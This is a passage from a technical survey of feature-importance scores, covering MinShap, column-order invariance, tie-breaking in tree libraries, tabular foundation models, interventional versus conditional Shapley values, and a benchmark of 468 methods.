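The scores depend on how the columns are grouped, though. If Y = X and the clone is outside X's group, each column scores ½ again. Grouping by correlation requires a cutoff, and a small change in the cutoff can move a column to another group and change every column's score.

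### Exposing redundant features

MinShap, a method from April 2026, has the opposite aim. It replaces the average in the Shapley value with the minimum, so a feature gets a positive score only if it adds something to every set of other features.

In the earlier chain from X₁ through X₂ and X₃ to Y, let v again be the variance of Y that a set of features explains. X₃ adds 3 if it comes first, 2 if only X₁ comes before it, and 1 if X₂ comes before it. X₂ adds nothing after X₃, and X₁ adds nothing after either of the others. The minimums for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are therefore 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X₃, which predicts Y as well as all three features together.

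MinShap relies on a condition called null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to some set of features, it must also add nothing to any larger set containing them. This condition fails when the target is the XOR of two independent fair coin tosses, because each toss adds nothing on its own but determines the target once the other is known. MinShap discards both tosses because each adds nothing to the empty set.

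*MinShap* gives a proof that the condition holds whenever the data are faithful to their causal graph (which excludes XOR) and the target causes none of the features. The earache example contradicts this. Cancer causes neither earaches nor gum chewing, yet earaches add nothing on their own and do add something once gum is in the set. If smoking is in the data, the method still gives the right answer, because earaches add nothing once all the other features are included. If smoking is missing, earaches get a minimum of zero even though dropping them makes predictions worse.

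When null monotonicity holds, a feature's smallest contribution across feature orders is zero if and only if its ablation score is zero, so any advantage over ablation must be statistical. *MinShap* tests for such an advantage on four simulated targets with 20 features and 3,000 rows. The method selects a feature only if its smallest contribution over 50 sampled orders exceeds a threshold. The competitors included LOCO, which tests whether removing a feature raises the prediction error.

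With gradient-boosted trees, MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO on all four targets, and more consistently. On average, two runs of MinShap shared 78% to 98% of the features that either run selected, compared with 67% to 74% for LOCO. With small samples, LOCO did better because MinShap missed too many useful features.

Removing features can also increase prediction error. On California house prices, MinShap with a random forest kept three of the eight features, while LOCO kept seven. The error was about 8% higher with MinShap's three.

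### Which score suits which user

The table shows the results of these rules on the chain before and after cloning X₃. The Owen value treats X₃ and its clone as one group, and UMFI uses linear regression.

| Rule | X₁, X₂, X₃ | After cloning (X₁, X₂, X₃, clone) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3, 5/6, 11/6 | 1/4, 7/12, 13/12, 13/12 |
| Owen value | 1/3, 5/6, 11/6 | 1/3, 5/6, 11/12, 11/12 |
| MCI | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
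| UMFI | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| MinShap | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose the three features are the activity levels of genes and Y is the severity of a disease. A scientist choosing which genes to study would want to know about X₁, since changing it would change everything further down the chain. MCI and UMFI both assign importance to X₁, and measuring another gene twice doesn't reduce its score. For a dozen or so genes, MCI is practical to compute and its scores are steadier than UMFI's. Only UMFI is practical for thousands of genes, and it is also the better choice if some measurements may be pure noise.

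An engineer who wants a model with fewer inputs needs a score that takes duplication into account. Catav and colleagues themselves advise against using scores like MCI to select features, because MCI rates both copies of X₃ highly when the model needs only one. MinShap correctly discards X₁ and X₂, but once X₃ has a copy, it discards all four columns. The engineer should therefore delete exact copies before running MinShap. Near-copies are harder to handle, because each adds so little once the model has the other that MinShap may discard both.

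## Invariance to the order of the features

The formulas for these scores don't depend on the order of the columns. But a program has to read the columns in some order, and that order can affect the result.

A feature-importance method is order-invariant if rearranging a table's columns never changes any feature's score. For example, if a method gives the columns (area, rooms) in a table of house prices the scores (0.4, 0.2), it must give (rooms, area) the scores (0.2, 0.4). If the method explains a fixed model, we also have to rearrange the model's inputs to match, so that the model still predicts the same price for the same house.

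Pries and colleagues prove that their method is order-invariant by noting that neither the Shapley formula nor their dependency measure uses column positions. The same proof works for any rule that computes scores from v, as long as v(S) doesn't depend on the positions of the columns in S. They can't think of a reason to want scores that depend on column order, but 288 of the 468 methods in their 2023 test failed an order check.

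### Row order and randomness

A program's results can depend on the order of the rows even if they don't depend on the order of the columns. *Why does row order matter when using xgboost (exact)*, a question on the forum of the gradient-boosting library XGBoost, describes results that changed when the user reordered only the rows. Random forests can also be sensitive to row order, because they typically choose each tree's training rows by row number. If we reorder the rows but keep the random seed (the number that starts the program's random number generator), the trees train on different data.

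A random method can give different scores on two runs with the same table, so it can't satisfy the definition literally. It can still be order-invariant in distribution, which means that rearranging the columns rearranges the probabilities of the possible scores in the same way. For Y = X with a clone, a decision tree that breaks ties with a fair coin gives the scores (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Swapping the columns leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the method is order-invariant in distribution.

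Fixing the seed makes the results repeatable but can break order invariance. If the seed makes the coin favour the second column, the clone gets all the credit before the swap and X gets it afterwards.

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, measured the effects of column order and random seed separately, using random forests and 100 simulated datasets with ten features each. Shuffling the columns changed the prediction error by 0.01% on average, while changing only the seed changed it by 0.14%.

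### Why identical columns must get equal scores

A deterministic, order-invariant method that sees only the data must give a feature and its clone the same score:

1. Let the two identical columns score a and b.
2. Swap them. The table still has the same numbers in the same places, so the method returns a and b again.
3. By order invariance, the scores must now be b and a.
4. Therefore a = b.

For a random method, the same argument shows that a and b have the same distribution and therefore the same average. They can still differ in every run, as they do when a coin toss settles the tie. The argument also holds only if the method ignores column names, since a language model could treat "income" and "income_copy" differently.

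A method can give identical features equal scores and still depend on the order of the features. Suppose a method merges identical columns, adds the merged features one at a time in column order, credits each with what it adds, and divides that credit equally among the copies. Copies always get equal scores, but in the house example, area scores 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second.

For a fixed model, order invariance forces two duplicated features to have equal scores only if the model treats them symmetrically. If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, swapping the inputs produces a different model, g(x₁, x₂) = x₂. Order invariance requires the first input of f to have the same score as the second input of g, so f can still give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. If the model is x₁ + x₂, the swap changes neither the model nor the data, so the two scores must be equal.

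### Ties in decision trees

Suppose a tree algorithm reads the columns from left to right and replaces the best split found so far only if a new one is strictly better. With Y = X and a clone, the two columns offer equally good splits, so the first column wins:

| Column order | Score of X | Score of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| X, clone | 1 | 0 |
| clone, X | 0 | 1 |

The tree's predictions are the same in both cases, so a test that compares only predictions would miss the problem.

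Ties also occur without clones. Height in inches offers the same splits as height in centimetres, as does any column that sorts the rows in the same order. Even unrelated features can tie in a small node. If a node contains one row from each of two classes, every feature that differs between the two rows separates them perfectly. *Instabilities in sample weights in trees*, a bug report for the Python library scikit-learn, describes two features with exactly the same improvement in purity. The developers suspected that the feature importances changed because of ties, or near-ties affected by rounding.

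According to scikit-learn's *Help on class DecisionTreeClassifier in module sklearn.tree.tree*, the library shuffles the features at every split, so equally good splits can lead to different trees unless the user fixes the seed. *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?* (Lemaître, 2018) explains that the first feature in the shuffled order wins a tie. Reordering the features therefore doesn't change each feature's probability of winning a tie, but it can change which feature wins for a fixed seed.

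XGBoost and LightGBM, another gradient-boosting library, instead break ties in favor of the column with the lower index. A reply in the scikit-learn discussion *Why does sklearn tree model "split" feature importance within identical features?* suggests the same rule, and the user who asked would also prefer one copy to get all the credit. This rule makes tie-breaking repeatable without a seed, but it makes the scores depend on the column order.

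### Other ways that column order affects scores

Many tree programs consider only a random subset of the features for each tree or split. If a program draws column numbers using a fixed seed, it draws the same numbers after we rearrange the columns, but those numbers now refer to different features. When the best feature is missing from a draw, the tree splits on another one, which also changes the splits available below it.

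Some programs fit a model by adjusting one coefficient at a time, in column order. Suppose y = x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and we fit a lasso to x and its clone. The lasso minimises

½ × (mean squared error) + λ(|b₁| + |b₂|).

With λ = 0.1 and both coefficients starting at zero, the program first sets b₁ to 0.9. The remaining error is 0.1x, and increasing b₂ would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error term, so b₂ stays at zero. The first column therefore gets all the weight, whichever copy it is. Coefficients of 0.45 each would reach the same minimum. Ridge regression has a single minimum, where the two coefficients are equal, so the column order doesn't matter once the program has converged.

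Sequential sums of squares, a common output of regression software, also follow the column-order rule. Each feature's score is the extra variation the model explains when that feature is added to the ones before it.

Break-down explanations apply the same idea to a single prediction. Starting from a reference input, they change one feature at a time to its actual value and record how the prediction changes. For the model x₁x₂ with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), the feature changed first gets 0 and the other gets 1. A program can avoid relying on column order by choosing the order from the data, for example by starting with the feature that has the largest effect on its own. Here, though, neither feature has an effect on its own, so the program still has to break a tie.

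### Averaging over all orders

Any deterministic method becomes order-invariant if we run it on all n! arrangements of the n columns and average each feature's scores. Rearranging the original table doesn't change the set of arrangements, so the averages stay the same. In the tree example, X and its clone would each get ½.

For sequential regression, this average is the Shapley value with explained variation as v, because a feature's credit in each order is the increase in explained variation when it is added after the features that precede it.

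The earlier chain, in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃ and X₃ influences Y, shows how much the order can matter:

| Order | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Depending on the order, X₂ can tie for first place, lead or score zero.

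### Averaging over only some orders

Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so programs usually use only a sample of them. If the sample is drawn uniformly at random, the scores are correct on average and their distribution does not depend on the order of the features, but each run has some error. With 100 random orders in the coin-toss example, each toss's score has a standard error of 0.05, so scores of 0.46 and 0.54 would not be unusual. With an odd number of orders, the two scores cannot be equal, because exactly one toss gets the credit in each order.

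More runs reduce this random error, but they don't help if the program always uses the same selection of orders. Suppose it uses the column order and its cyclic shifts, so that each feature takes each position once. For the chain with columns in the order X₁, X₂, X₃, the shifts are (X₂, X₃, X₁) and (X₃, X₁, X₂), and the average scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1/3, 1 and 5/3. If the columns are in the order X₁, X₃, X₂, the same procedure uses the other three rows of the table, and the average scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1/3, 2/3 and 2. Rerunning the program on either column order reproduces the same scores, but neither set equals the Shapley values.

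Another common shortcut is to pair each sampled order with its reverse. For two features, one pair covers both orders, so the scores are exact. With three features, one pair can give identical features different scores. Suppose the model computes the XOR of X₁ and X₂, and the data also includes a clone of X₁. In the order (X₁, clone, X₂), X₂ gets all the credit, and in the reverse order the clone gets it. Averaged over the pair, X₁ scores 0 and its clone scores ½.

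### Using causal order on purpose

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that equal treatment of all orders is sometimes a mistake. If one feature completely determines another, a user may want the cause to get all the credit. They replace the equal average over orders with a weighted one:

score(i) = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and the features before it in π) − v(the features before i in π) ],

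where the sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) are zero or positive and add up to 1. Any choice of weights satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but unequal weights generally violate symmetry.

One choice gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero weight to the rest. In the chain, only the order X₁, X₂, X₃ qualifies, and each feature scores 1, the variance added at its step. The opposite choice puts effects before their causes, which gives all the credit to X₃, the immediate cause of Y. The user can also specify only part of the causal order, for example that one feature comes before all the others, and average equally over the orders consistent with it.

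These scores don't depend on column order, because each weight is attached to a feature and moves with it when the columns are reordered. They can give two identical columns different scores because the method uses information that isn't in the data, namely which column is the cause. So they are consistent with both the proof about clones and Pries and colleagues' view that column order should never matter.

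Frye and colleagues tested the idea on census data, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and when it comes first it gets credit for the information it shares with them. The asymmetric value is therefore useful for measuring how far sex predicts income by any route, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much the network uses the sex column directly.

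Martin and Haufe object instead that a modified version of asymmetric Shapley values treats intermediate variables inconsistently. It correctly gives breakfast a score of zero in their diabetes example, because breakfast comes first in the causal order and doesn't predict diabetes on its own. When X affects Y only through M, X comes before M and gets credit for everything it predicts on its own. But when the arrows are reversed, as when a disease causes a fever and the fever causes sweating, fever comes before sweating. Sweating then adds nothing to the prediction and scores zero, so a researcher looking for symptoms of the disease would miss it.

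The software package described in *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric Shapley values from a partial causal order, in which the user can group features whose order is unknown. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) studies how to compute these values efficiently.

In text and time series, position is part of the data, so we shouldn't expect a score to ignore it. *OrdShap* (2025) gives separate scores to a feature's value and its position. On film reviews, moving sentences around barely changed the model's output, which suggests the model could predict sentiment without relying on sentence order.

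### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that learns from many datasets in advance. Given a new table with labelled rows, it predicts the missing labels without further training. Several of these models mark the position of each column, so their predictions can change with the column order.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of column order on 49 classification datasets. After a random rearrangement of the columns, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 each predicted the same class as before for 98.2% of the rows on average. Over 15 trials per dataset, the median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 2.67 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 1.54 for TabICLv2, and the largest gap was about 8. The trials used five random seeds, which also determined the held-out rows, so some of the gap may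 not be due to column order.

A third model, Mitra, has no position markers and is order-invariant apart from rounding. Removing the position weights from TabPFNv2 left its average accuracy unchanged at 85.4% but didn't make it fully order-invariant. TabPFNv2 also processes features in pairs, so a reordering that splits the pairs can still change its predictions.

Designers add position markers because a model needs to tell columns apart. Biloš and colleagues give an example with three random bits, where the target equals the first bit. A model that only averages the values in a row can't distinguish 100 from 010 or 001, so it can be right on at most six of the eight possible rows. They suggest that Mitra avoids this problem by using the known labels early and never compressing a row into a single vector.

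Liu and colleagues found similar effects in regression. With ten features and a linear target, shuffling the columns changed TabPFN's error by an average of 3.04% with 20 labelled rows and 0.75% with 4,000. Repeating a run without shuffling gave identical predictions, so randomness can't explain the difference. For GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose language model, the change reached 11.68%.

*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) found no significant difference in performance ranks between five column orders for a model that isn't order-invariant by design. The test compared ranks across whole benchmarks, so it could miss large changes on individual datasets. *TRL-Bench* (2026) found that models' numerical representations of rows were often less stable when the columns were reordered than when the rows were.

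These experiments measured predictions or representations, and the effect on importance scores could be larger or smaller. For example, permutation importance can be calculated as the difference between two accuracies. If reordering the columns changes 1.8% of the predicted classes used for each accuracy, the score can move by up to 3.6 percentage points, which may be more than a minor feature's score.

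Removing features can also break order invariance. If we delete the third column, the fourth moves into its place, and a model with position markers may process it differently. The value v(S) then depends on the column order, and so do even exact Shapley values. A column that contributes nothing could get a non-zero score because deleting it shifts the others.

Averaging predictions over several column orders makes them depend less on the order, and Biloš and colleagues say this is one reason released models combine several runs. Some dependence remains when only some of the orders are used, as with sampled Shapley values. *GOTabPFN* (2026) instead chooses one order, placing related features next to each other. If a program computes that order from the data alone, the original column order matters only when there are ties.

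*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents a neural network, a foundation model that outputs importance scores directly. To score a feature, the network moves the explained model's prediction and that feature to the first two columns. The feature's original position therefore doesn't matter, but the order of the remaining features still can. Suppose the columns are X, A and a clone of X, and the remaining features keep their order. The network receives (X, A, clone) when it scores X and (clone, X, A) when it scores the clone, so it may give them different scores. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that the raw scores may not satisfy symmetry or efficiency. Their correction step makes the scores add up to the right total, but it doesn't guarantee equal scores for identical columns.

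## An unused copy of a used feature: where the requirements conflict

A method that sees only the data must give identical columns equal scores if it is order-invariant, but a method that explains a model need not. The simplest model that separates two identical columns returns its first input and ignores its second:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

Suppose x₂ equals x₁ in every row, as when a table contains floor area twice and the model reads only the first column. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the data are centred, so that each column averages 0. For a row where both columns equal x, the model predicts x, and an efficient method must divide x between the two columns. Two of the requirements from earlier sections now give different answers:

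- An unused feature gets zero, so the scores are (x, 0).
- Features with identical information get equal credit, so the scores are (x/2, x/2).

Giving up efficiency doesn't help much. The first requirement fixes the score of x₂ at 0, and the second then fixes the score of x₁ at 0 too, even though x₁ is the one column that determines every prediction.

### Two ways to fill in missing features

Both (x, 0) and (x/2, x/2) are Shapley values. They come from value functions that differ in how they fill in the features outside S.

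The interventional value function keeps the features in S at their values in the row being explained and takes the others from randomly chosen rows, whatever the values in S are:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all rows.

The conditional value function averages the model's predictions over only the rows that match on S:

v(S) = average of f(X) over the rows where X_S = x_S.

Suppose we know a home has 200 square metres but not how many rooms it has. The interventional version fills in room counts from all homes, including one-room flats, while the conditional version uses only those from homes with 200 square metres. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that the interventional version breaks only the link between the known and the missing features. The missing features stay linked to one another because their values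 come from the same row.

For the unused copy, the two versions give these values:

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x | x |
| x₂ | 0 | x |
| both | x | x |

The interventional and conditional versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional version then fills in x₁ from random rows, and the average is 0. The conditional version uses only rows where x₂ = x, where x₁ also equals x.

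The Shapley values follow from the two possible orders:

1. Under the interventional version, x₁ adds x whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds 0 both times. The scores are (x, 0).
2. Under the conditional version, whichever column comes first adds x, and the other adds 0. Each column comes first in one of the two orders, so the scores are (x/2, x/2).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through the same model in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using columns that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average prediction is then ½, and the unused copy's conditional score is ¼ in rows with a 1 and −¼ in rows with a 0. They explain that f doesn't use x₂, but x₂ is not null under the conditional v, so the null-player axiom doesn't apply to it.

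An exact copy is the extreme case of correlation. If the two columns are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the expected prediction given only x₂ is ρx₂. The conditional scores are x₁ − ρx₂/2 and ρx₂/2, while the interventional scores are still x₁ and 0. The two versions agree when ρ = 0, as they do for any model whose features are all independent.

### The objection to crediting unused features

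Sundararajan and Najmi state their axioms in terms of the model rather than v, and the conditional version fails under that reading. In their counterexample, the model is y² and ignores x. Nearly all rows have x = 1 and y = 1 or 2, and a tiny fraction have x = 5 and y = 5. For one of those rare rows, the prediction is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5. Since x = 5 implies y = 5, x gets half of the difference, about 11.25.

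The same thing happens on a larger scale with real data. If no other row shares any value with the row being explained, any single feature value identifies that row. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score, whether the model uses it or not. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a table is enough to cause this. One remedy is to count nearby values as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depend on how close values must be to match. In their test on 442 diabetes patients, a lasso model used three of the ten features, and the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

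Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, sets missing features to the values of one chosen reference input. They prove that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model. One of those axioms requires zero importance for unused features, so the theorem can't be used to justify that requirement to someone who doubts it.

Janzing and colleagues give a causal reason for assigning zero importance to the unused copy. They distinguish the real properties of a house from the numbers entered into the program. A house's floor area and room count may influence each other or have a common cause, but the numbers entered are only causes of the output, and we can change one without changing the others. Changing the second input of f never changes the output, so that input has no effect. The argument needs no causal knowledge about houses, because its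 only causal claim is that inputs determine outputs.

They also tested both versions on linear models, with simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and the interventional scores were much closer to the correct ones. But they defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the formula for the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. So the test shows only that the conditional version computes something else, which both sides already accept.

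*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses causal relations in the world. It defines v(S) as the expected prediction after an experimenter sets the features in S and lets their effects follow. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the scores are (x, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ also sets x₁, and the scores are (x/2, x/2), even though the program does not use x₂.

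Defenders of the conditional version reply that an unused feature can still matter. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which a lender that doesn't use race discriminates through a proxy such as the applicant's neighbourhood. A score of zero for race would describe the program correctly but miss the discrimination. The reply has some merit, but conditional scores are an imprecise way to find proxies. In the example with ρ = 0.5, a row with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 gets an exactly average prediction, yet x₁ scores −0.5 and x₂ scores 0.5. A direct check of how well race predicts the model's output would be easier to interpret.

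### The objection to impossible inputs

The interventional version is also flawed, because it computes v when only x₂ is known by running the model on rows where x₁ and x₂ differ. No such rows occur in the data, so the scores depend on how the model extrapolates, as they do with permutation importance.

For f, this does no harm, because we know its formula everywhere. A trained model is less predictable. Consider the family of models

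x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂).

On real rows the bracket is 0, so every member predicts x, and no test on real data can distinguish them. The interventional scores are (1 + c)x for the original feature and −cx for the copy. They are (x, 0) for the original model (c = 0), (0, x) for the model that uses only the copy (c = −1), and (10x, −9x) for c = 9. The conditional scores are (x/2, x/2) for every c.

A dishonest developer can exploit this freedom. If x₁ is a protected attribute, switching from c = 0 to c = −1 reduces its interventional score to zero without changing the decision for any real person. Kumar and colleagues cite a more elaborate attack by Slack and others, in which models discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial rows that SHAP generates, so the scores look fair.

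The defence of evaluating a model on impossible inputs is that a method needs them, or access to the model's internals, to give an unused copy zero and the used feature a nonzero score. If columns x₁ and x₂ are identical in the data, a model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ make the same prediction for every real row. A method that uses only those predictions must therefore give both models the same scores. If it gives unused features zero, it must give both columns zero, including the one the model uses.

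Conditional scores avoid impossible rows but have other drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues note that these scores require a separate conditional distribution for every set of features, and that estimating the distributions takes further models. The scores also depend on which columns the user includes. If the table contains nine unused copies of x₁, the conditional score of x₁ falls to x/10, even though the model f hasn't changed. The interventional score stays at x. It therefore satisfies efficiency and is unaffected by duplication, which is possible here only because the unused copies don't get the same credit as x₁.

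### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and conclude that the Shapley value is ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) disagree in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that each version is right for a different purpose, because interventional scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data.

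Health survey data on 25,535 people illustrate the difference between interventional and conditional scores. A linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but doesn't use body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index is therefore zero. Its conditional score is not zero, because it is correlated with the features the model uses, and the scores of those features shrink.

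Two further experiments test whether each version suits its purpose. In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether loan applicants will default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by score and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They had to, because resetting a feature to its average in such a model changes the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional score. The experiment still fairly illustrates what a rejected applicant needs, since changing a feature that the bank's model ignores doesn't help the applicant.

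In the second experiment, they took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by average score. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 true genes. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional scores give some credit back to the dropped genes.

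This result is more informative, because it wasn't guaranteed in advance. But Chen and colleagues also matched it much faster by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which penalises both the absolute values and the squares of the coefficients, and so spreads weight over correlated features. Interventional scores for the elastic net found about as many true genes as conditional scores for the lasso. Preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

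So a scientist can share credit among related features either in the scores or in the model. Sharing it in the model is often more practical, at least for linear models. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* proposes splitting the score into a part for the model and a part for the dependence between features, which suits users who want to see both. In the example, the conditional scores (x/2, x/2) are the interventional scores (x, 0) plus a transfer of x/2 from the used column to its copy.

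### What SHAP software computes

The original SHAP paper (2017) defined v(S) as the conditional average, but its general-purpose algorithm approximated this average by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right quantity and that efforts to approximate the conditional average more closely made the method worse.

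The current SHAP software offers both interventional and conditional scores. Its general-purpose explainer, Kernel SHAP, gives interventional scores because it fills in missing features from a background dataset that the user supplies. For linear models, the Independent and Partition options give interventional scores, and the Impute option gives conditional ones. The SHAP documentation describes this choice in Chen and colleagues' terms.

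For tree models, according to the SHAP documentation, the tree explainer computes interventional scores by default if the user supplies a background dataset, and otherwise uses a "tree path dependent" mode. Version 0.47 introduced this automatic choice. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the path-dependent mode follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went down each. The tree explainer in the shapiq package uses the path-dependent mode unless the user asks for the interventional one.

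The path-dependent mode gives the copy a score of zero, unlike the conditional version in the example, even though Kumar and colleagues classify this mode as conditional. A tree that never splits on x₂ stores nothing about x₂, so knowing x₂ can't change v. SHAP's tree explainer therefore gives unused features zero in both modes. Getting the equal split for a tree model requires other software, such as the R package shapr, which Janzing and colleagues used to compute conditional scores.

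### A perfect model and its data

Harel and colleagues state an axiom, data-model consistency: if a model predicts the target without error, each feature has the same importance for the model as for the data. Under this axiom, the choice between explaining the model and explaining the data does not matter for such a model.

Their second theorem shows that the axiom fails in combination with two properties that they derive from SHAP. The first is that unused features get zero. The second, which they call triviality, includes the requirement that if a set of features has a non-zero value, at least one feature in it has a non-zero score. The proof uses a dataset with a feature X and a clone, where X determines the target:

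1. Build one model that uses only X and another that uses only the clone. Both predict perfectly.
2. By consistency, the scores for the data equal the scores for the first model, and they also equal the scores for the second.
3. The clone is unused in the first model, so it scores zero for the data. X is unused in the second, so it scores zero too.
4. By triviality, every set of features must then have a value of zero.

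The conclusion is absurd, because X determines the target.

The second property doesn't hold for Shapley values in general. In the earlier XOR example with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), each feature alone has a value of 1, yet both scores are zero. The proof still works if we replace triviality with efficiency. The two zero scores must then add up to the value of X and its clone together, so that value is zero. Either column alone carries the same information as the pair, so its value is also zero.

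The first property also depends on the version of SHAP. Interventional scores give unused features zero, so by the theorem they must violate consistency, and the two perfect models do get different scores. Conditional scores satisfy consistency. Both models agree with the target on every real row, so averaging over matching rows gives the same v for either model as for the target. These scores don't contradict the theorem because they give credit to unused features.

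The theorem also needs the duplicated columns, or at least some combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. If every combination occurs, any two perfect models are the same function, and the first step of the proof is impossible.

Ordinary training produces such pairs of models without anyone designing them, as in Harel and colleagues' example of the lasso and ridge regression. In the earlier calculation for y = x with a clone, the lasso gave one column a weight of 0.9 and the other 0. A ridge regression with a suitable penalty gives each column 0.45, so the two models make identical predictions. Their scores are as follows:

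| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.9x, 0 | 0.45x, 0.45x |
| Ridge | 0.45x, 0.45x | 0.45x, 0.45x |

The interventional scores correctly show that the lasso uses only one column, but it could equally well have selected the other. Readers are most likely to mistake the unused column's zero score for a fact about the world when the two columns are nearly the same by construction, such as the mean and the maximum of the same series of measurements.

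### Starting from different axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that efficiency and zero for unused features together determine the scores of any model that uses a single feature. That feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the prediction for the reference input, and every other feature gets zero. For f, this rules out the equal split regardless of the data.

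They therefore drop both axioms. They keep linearity, which requires the scores of a sum of models to be the sums of their scores, and add a continuity condition, which requires one model's scores to approach another's as its predictions do so everywhere. They then build scores from simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The user decides how to score these boxes, and that decision determines the scores of every continuous model, because sums of boxes can approximate any such model. Each feature's score is a weighted average of the model's outputs, or more generally an integral in which some weights can be negative, and the weights depend on how the user scored the boxes.

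This framework can give either side's answer, depending on the weights. One choice of weights scores feature j by the average prediction over rows that match on feature j alone. In the unused-copy example, the scores are then (x, x), so each column gets full credit. Another choice fixes feature j and takes the other features from random rows, which gives (x, 0). The framework gives no reason to prefer either, so one still has to choose between conditional and interventional value functions, now by choosing the weights.

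The zero in (x, 0) also depends on the columns being centred. If they are instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the second choice gives the unused copy a score of ½, because the average prediction is ½ whatever x₂ is. Subtracting the average prediction from every score would restore the zero. It would also change the equal scores (x, x) to (x − ½, x − ½), which are still equal, so the user would still have to choose between equal scores and a zero for the unused copy.

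## A 2023 test of 468 methods on 28 synthetic datasets

Most people compute importance scores with software, and few packages come with proofs about those scores, so Pries and colleagues ran 468 methods on small datasets designed to produce counterexamples. They included every classification method whose code they found in R or Python, plus some that were easy to write, and called this the largest known collection. One of the 468 is their own method, BP-FI, and all 18 tests check properties they had already proved for it.

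### BP-FI

BP-FI computes Shapley values with the Berkelmans-Pries dependency as v. Because this v lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when a set gains a feature, several properties follow:

- Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to the target's dependency on all the features.
- With n features, a feature scores at least 1/n of its own dependency, because it comes first in 1/n of the orders.
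- A feature X that determines the target has the top score, possibly tied. Adding X to any set raises v to 1, so no other feature can add more to that set, and after X the others add nothing.
- Merging some of a feature's values, for example by rounding, never raises its score.

BP-FI describes a dataset, but it can also describe a model if the user replaces the target column with the model's predictions. Computing BP-FI exactly requires calculating v for every set of features. The user can also use the stored values to find which set of, say, three features the target depends on most.

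Continuous features have to be binned first. Pries and colleagues warn that too few bins hide real information and too many make a feature look more important than it is. They leave the best way of choosing bins to future research.

### Six families of datasets

All 28 datasets contain only discrete values, and they belong to six families.

| Family | Datasets | Target and features | BP-FI scores in the simplest version |
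|---|---|---|---|
| Binary system | 5 | Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃, with three fair bits; variants add a clone of X₁ and the columns Y² and Y³ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Null system | 2 | Y and three features are independent fair bits; a variant adds a constant column | 0, 0, 0 |
| Increasing bins | 3 | Y takes 1,000 values, and the features are Y rounded down to 10, 50 or 1,000 levels; variants add more such columns or a clone | 0.297, 0.342, 0.361 |
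| Dependent system | 3 | Y = X₁, and the other two columns are noise or powers of Y | 1, 0, 0 |
| XOR | 4 | Y is 1 when two fair bits differ; variants drop one bit, or add a clone or a noise bit | ½, ½ |
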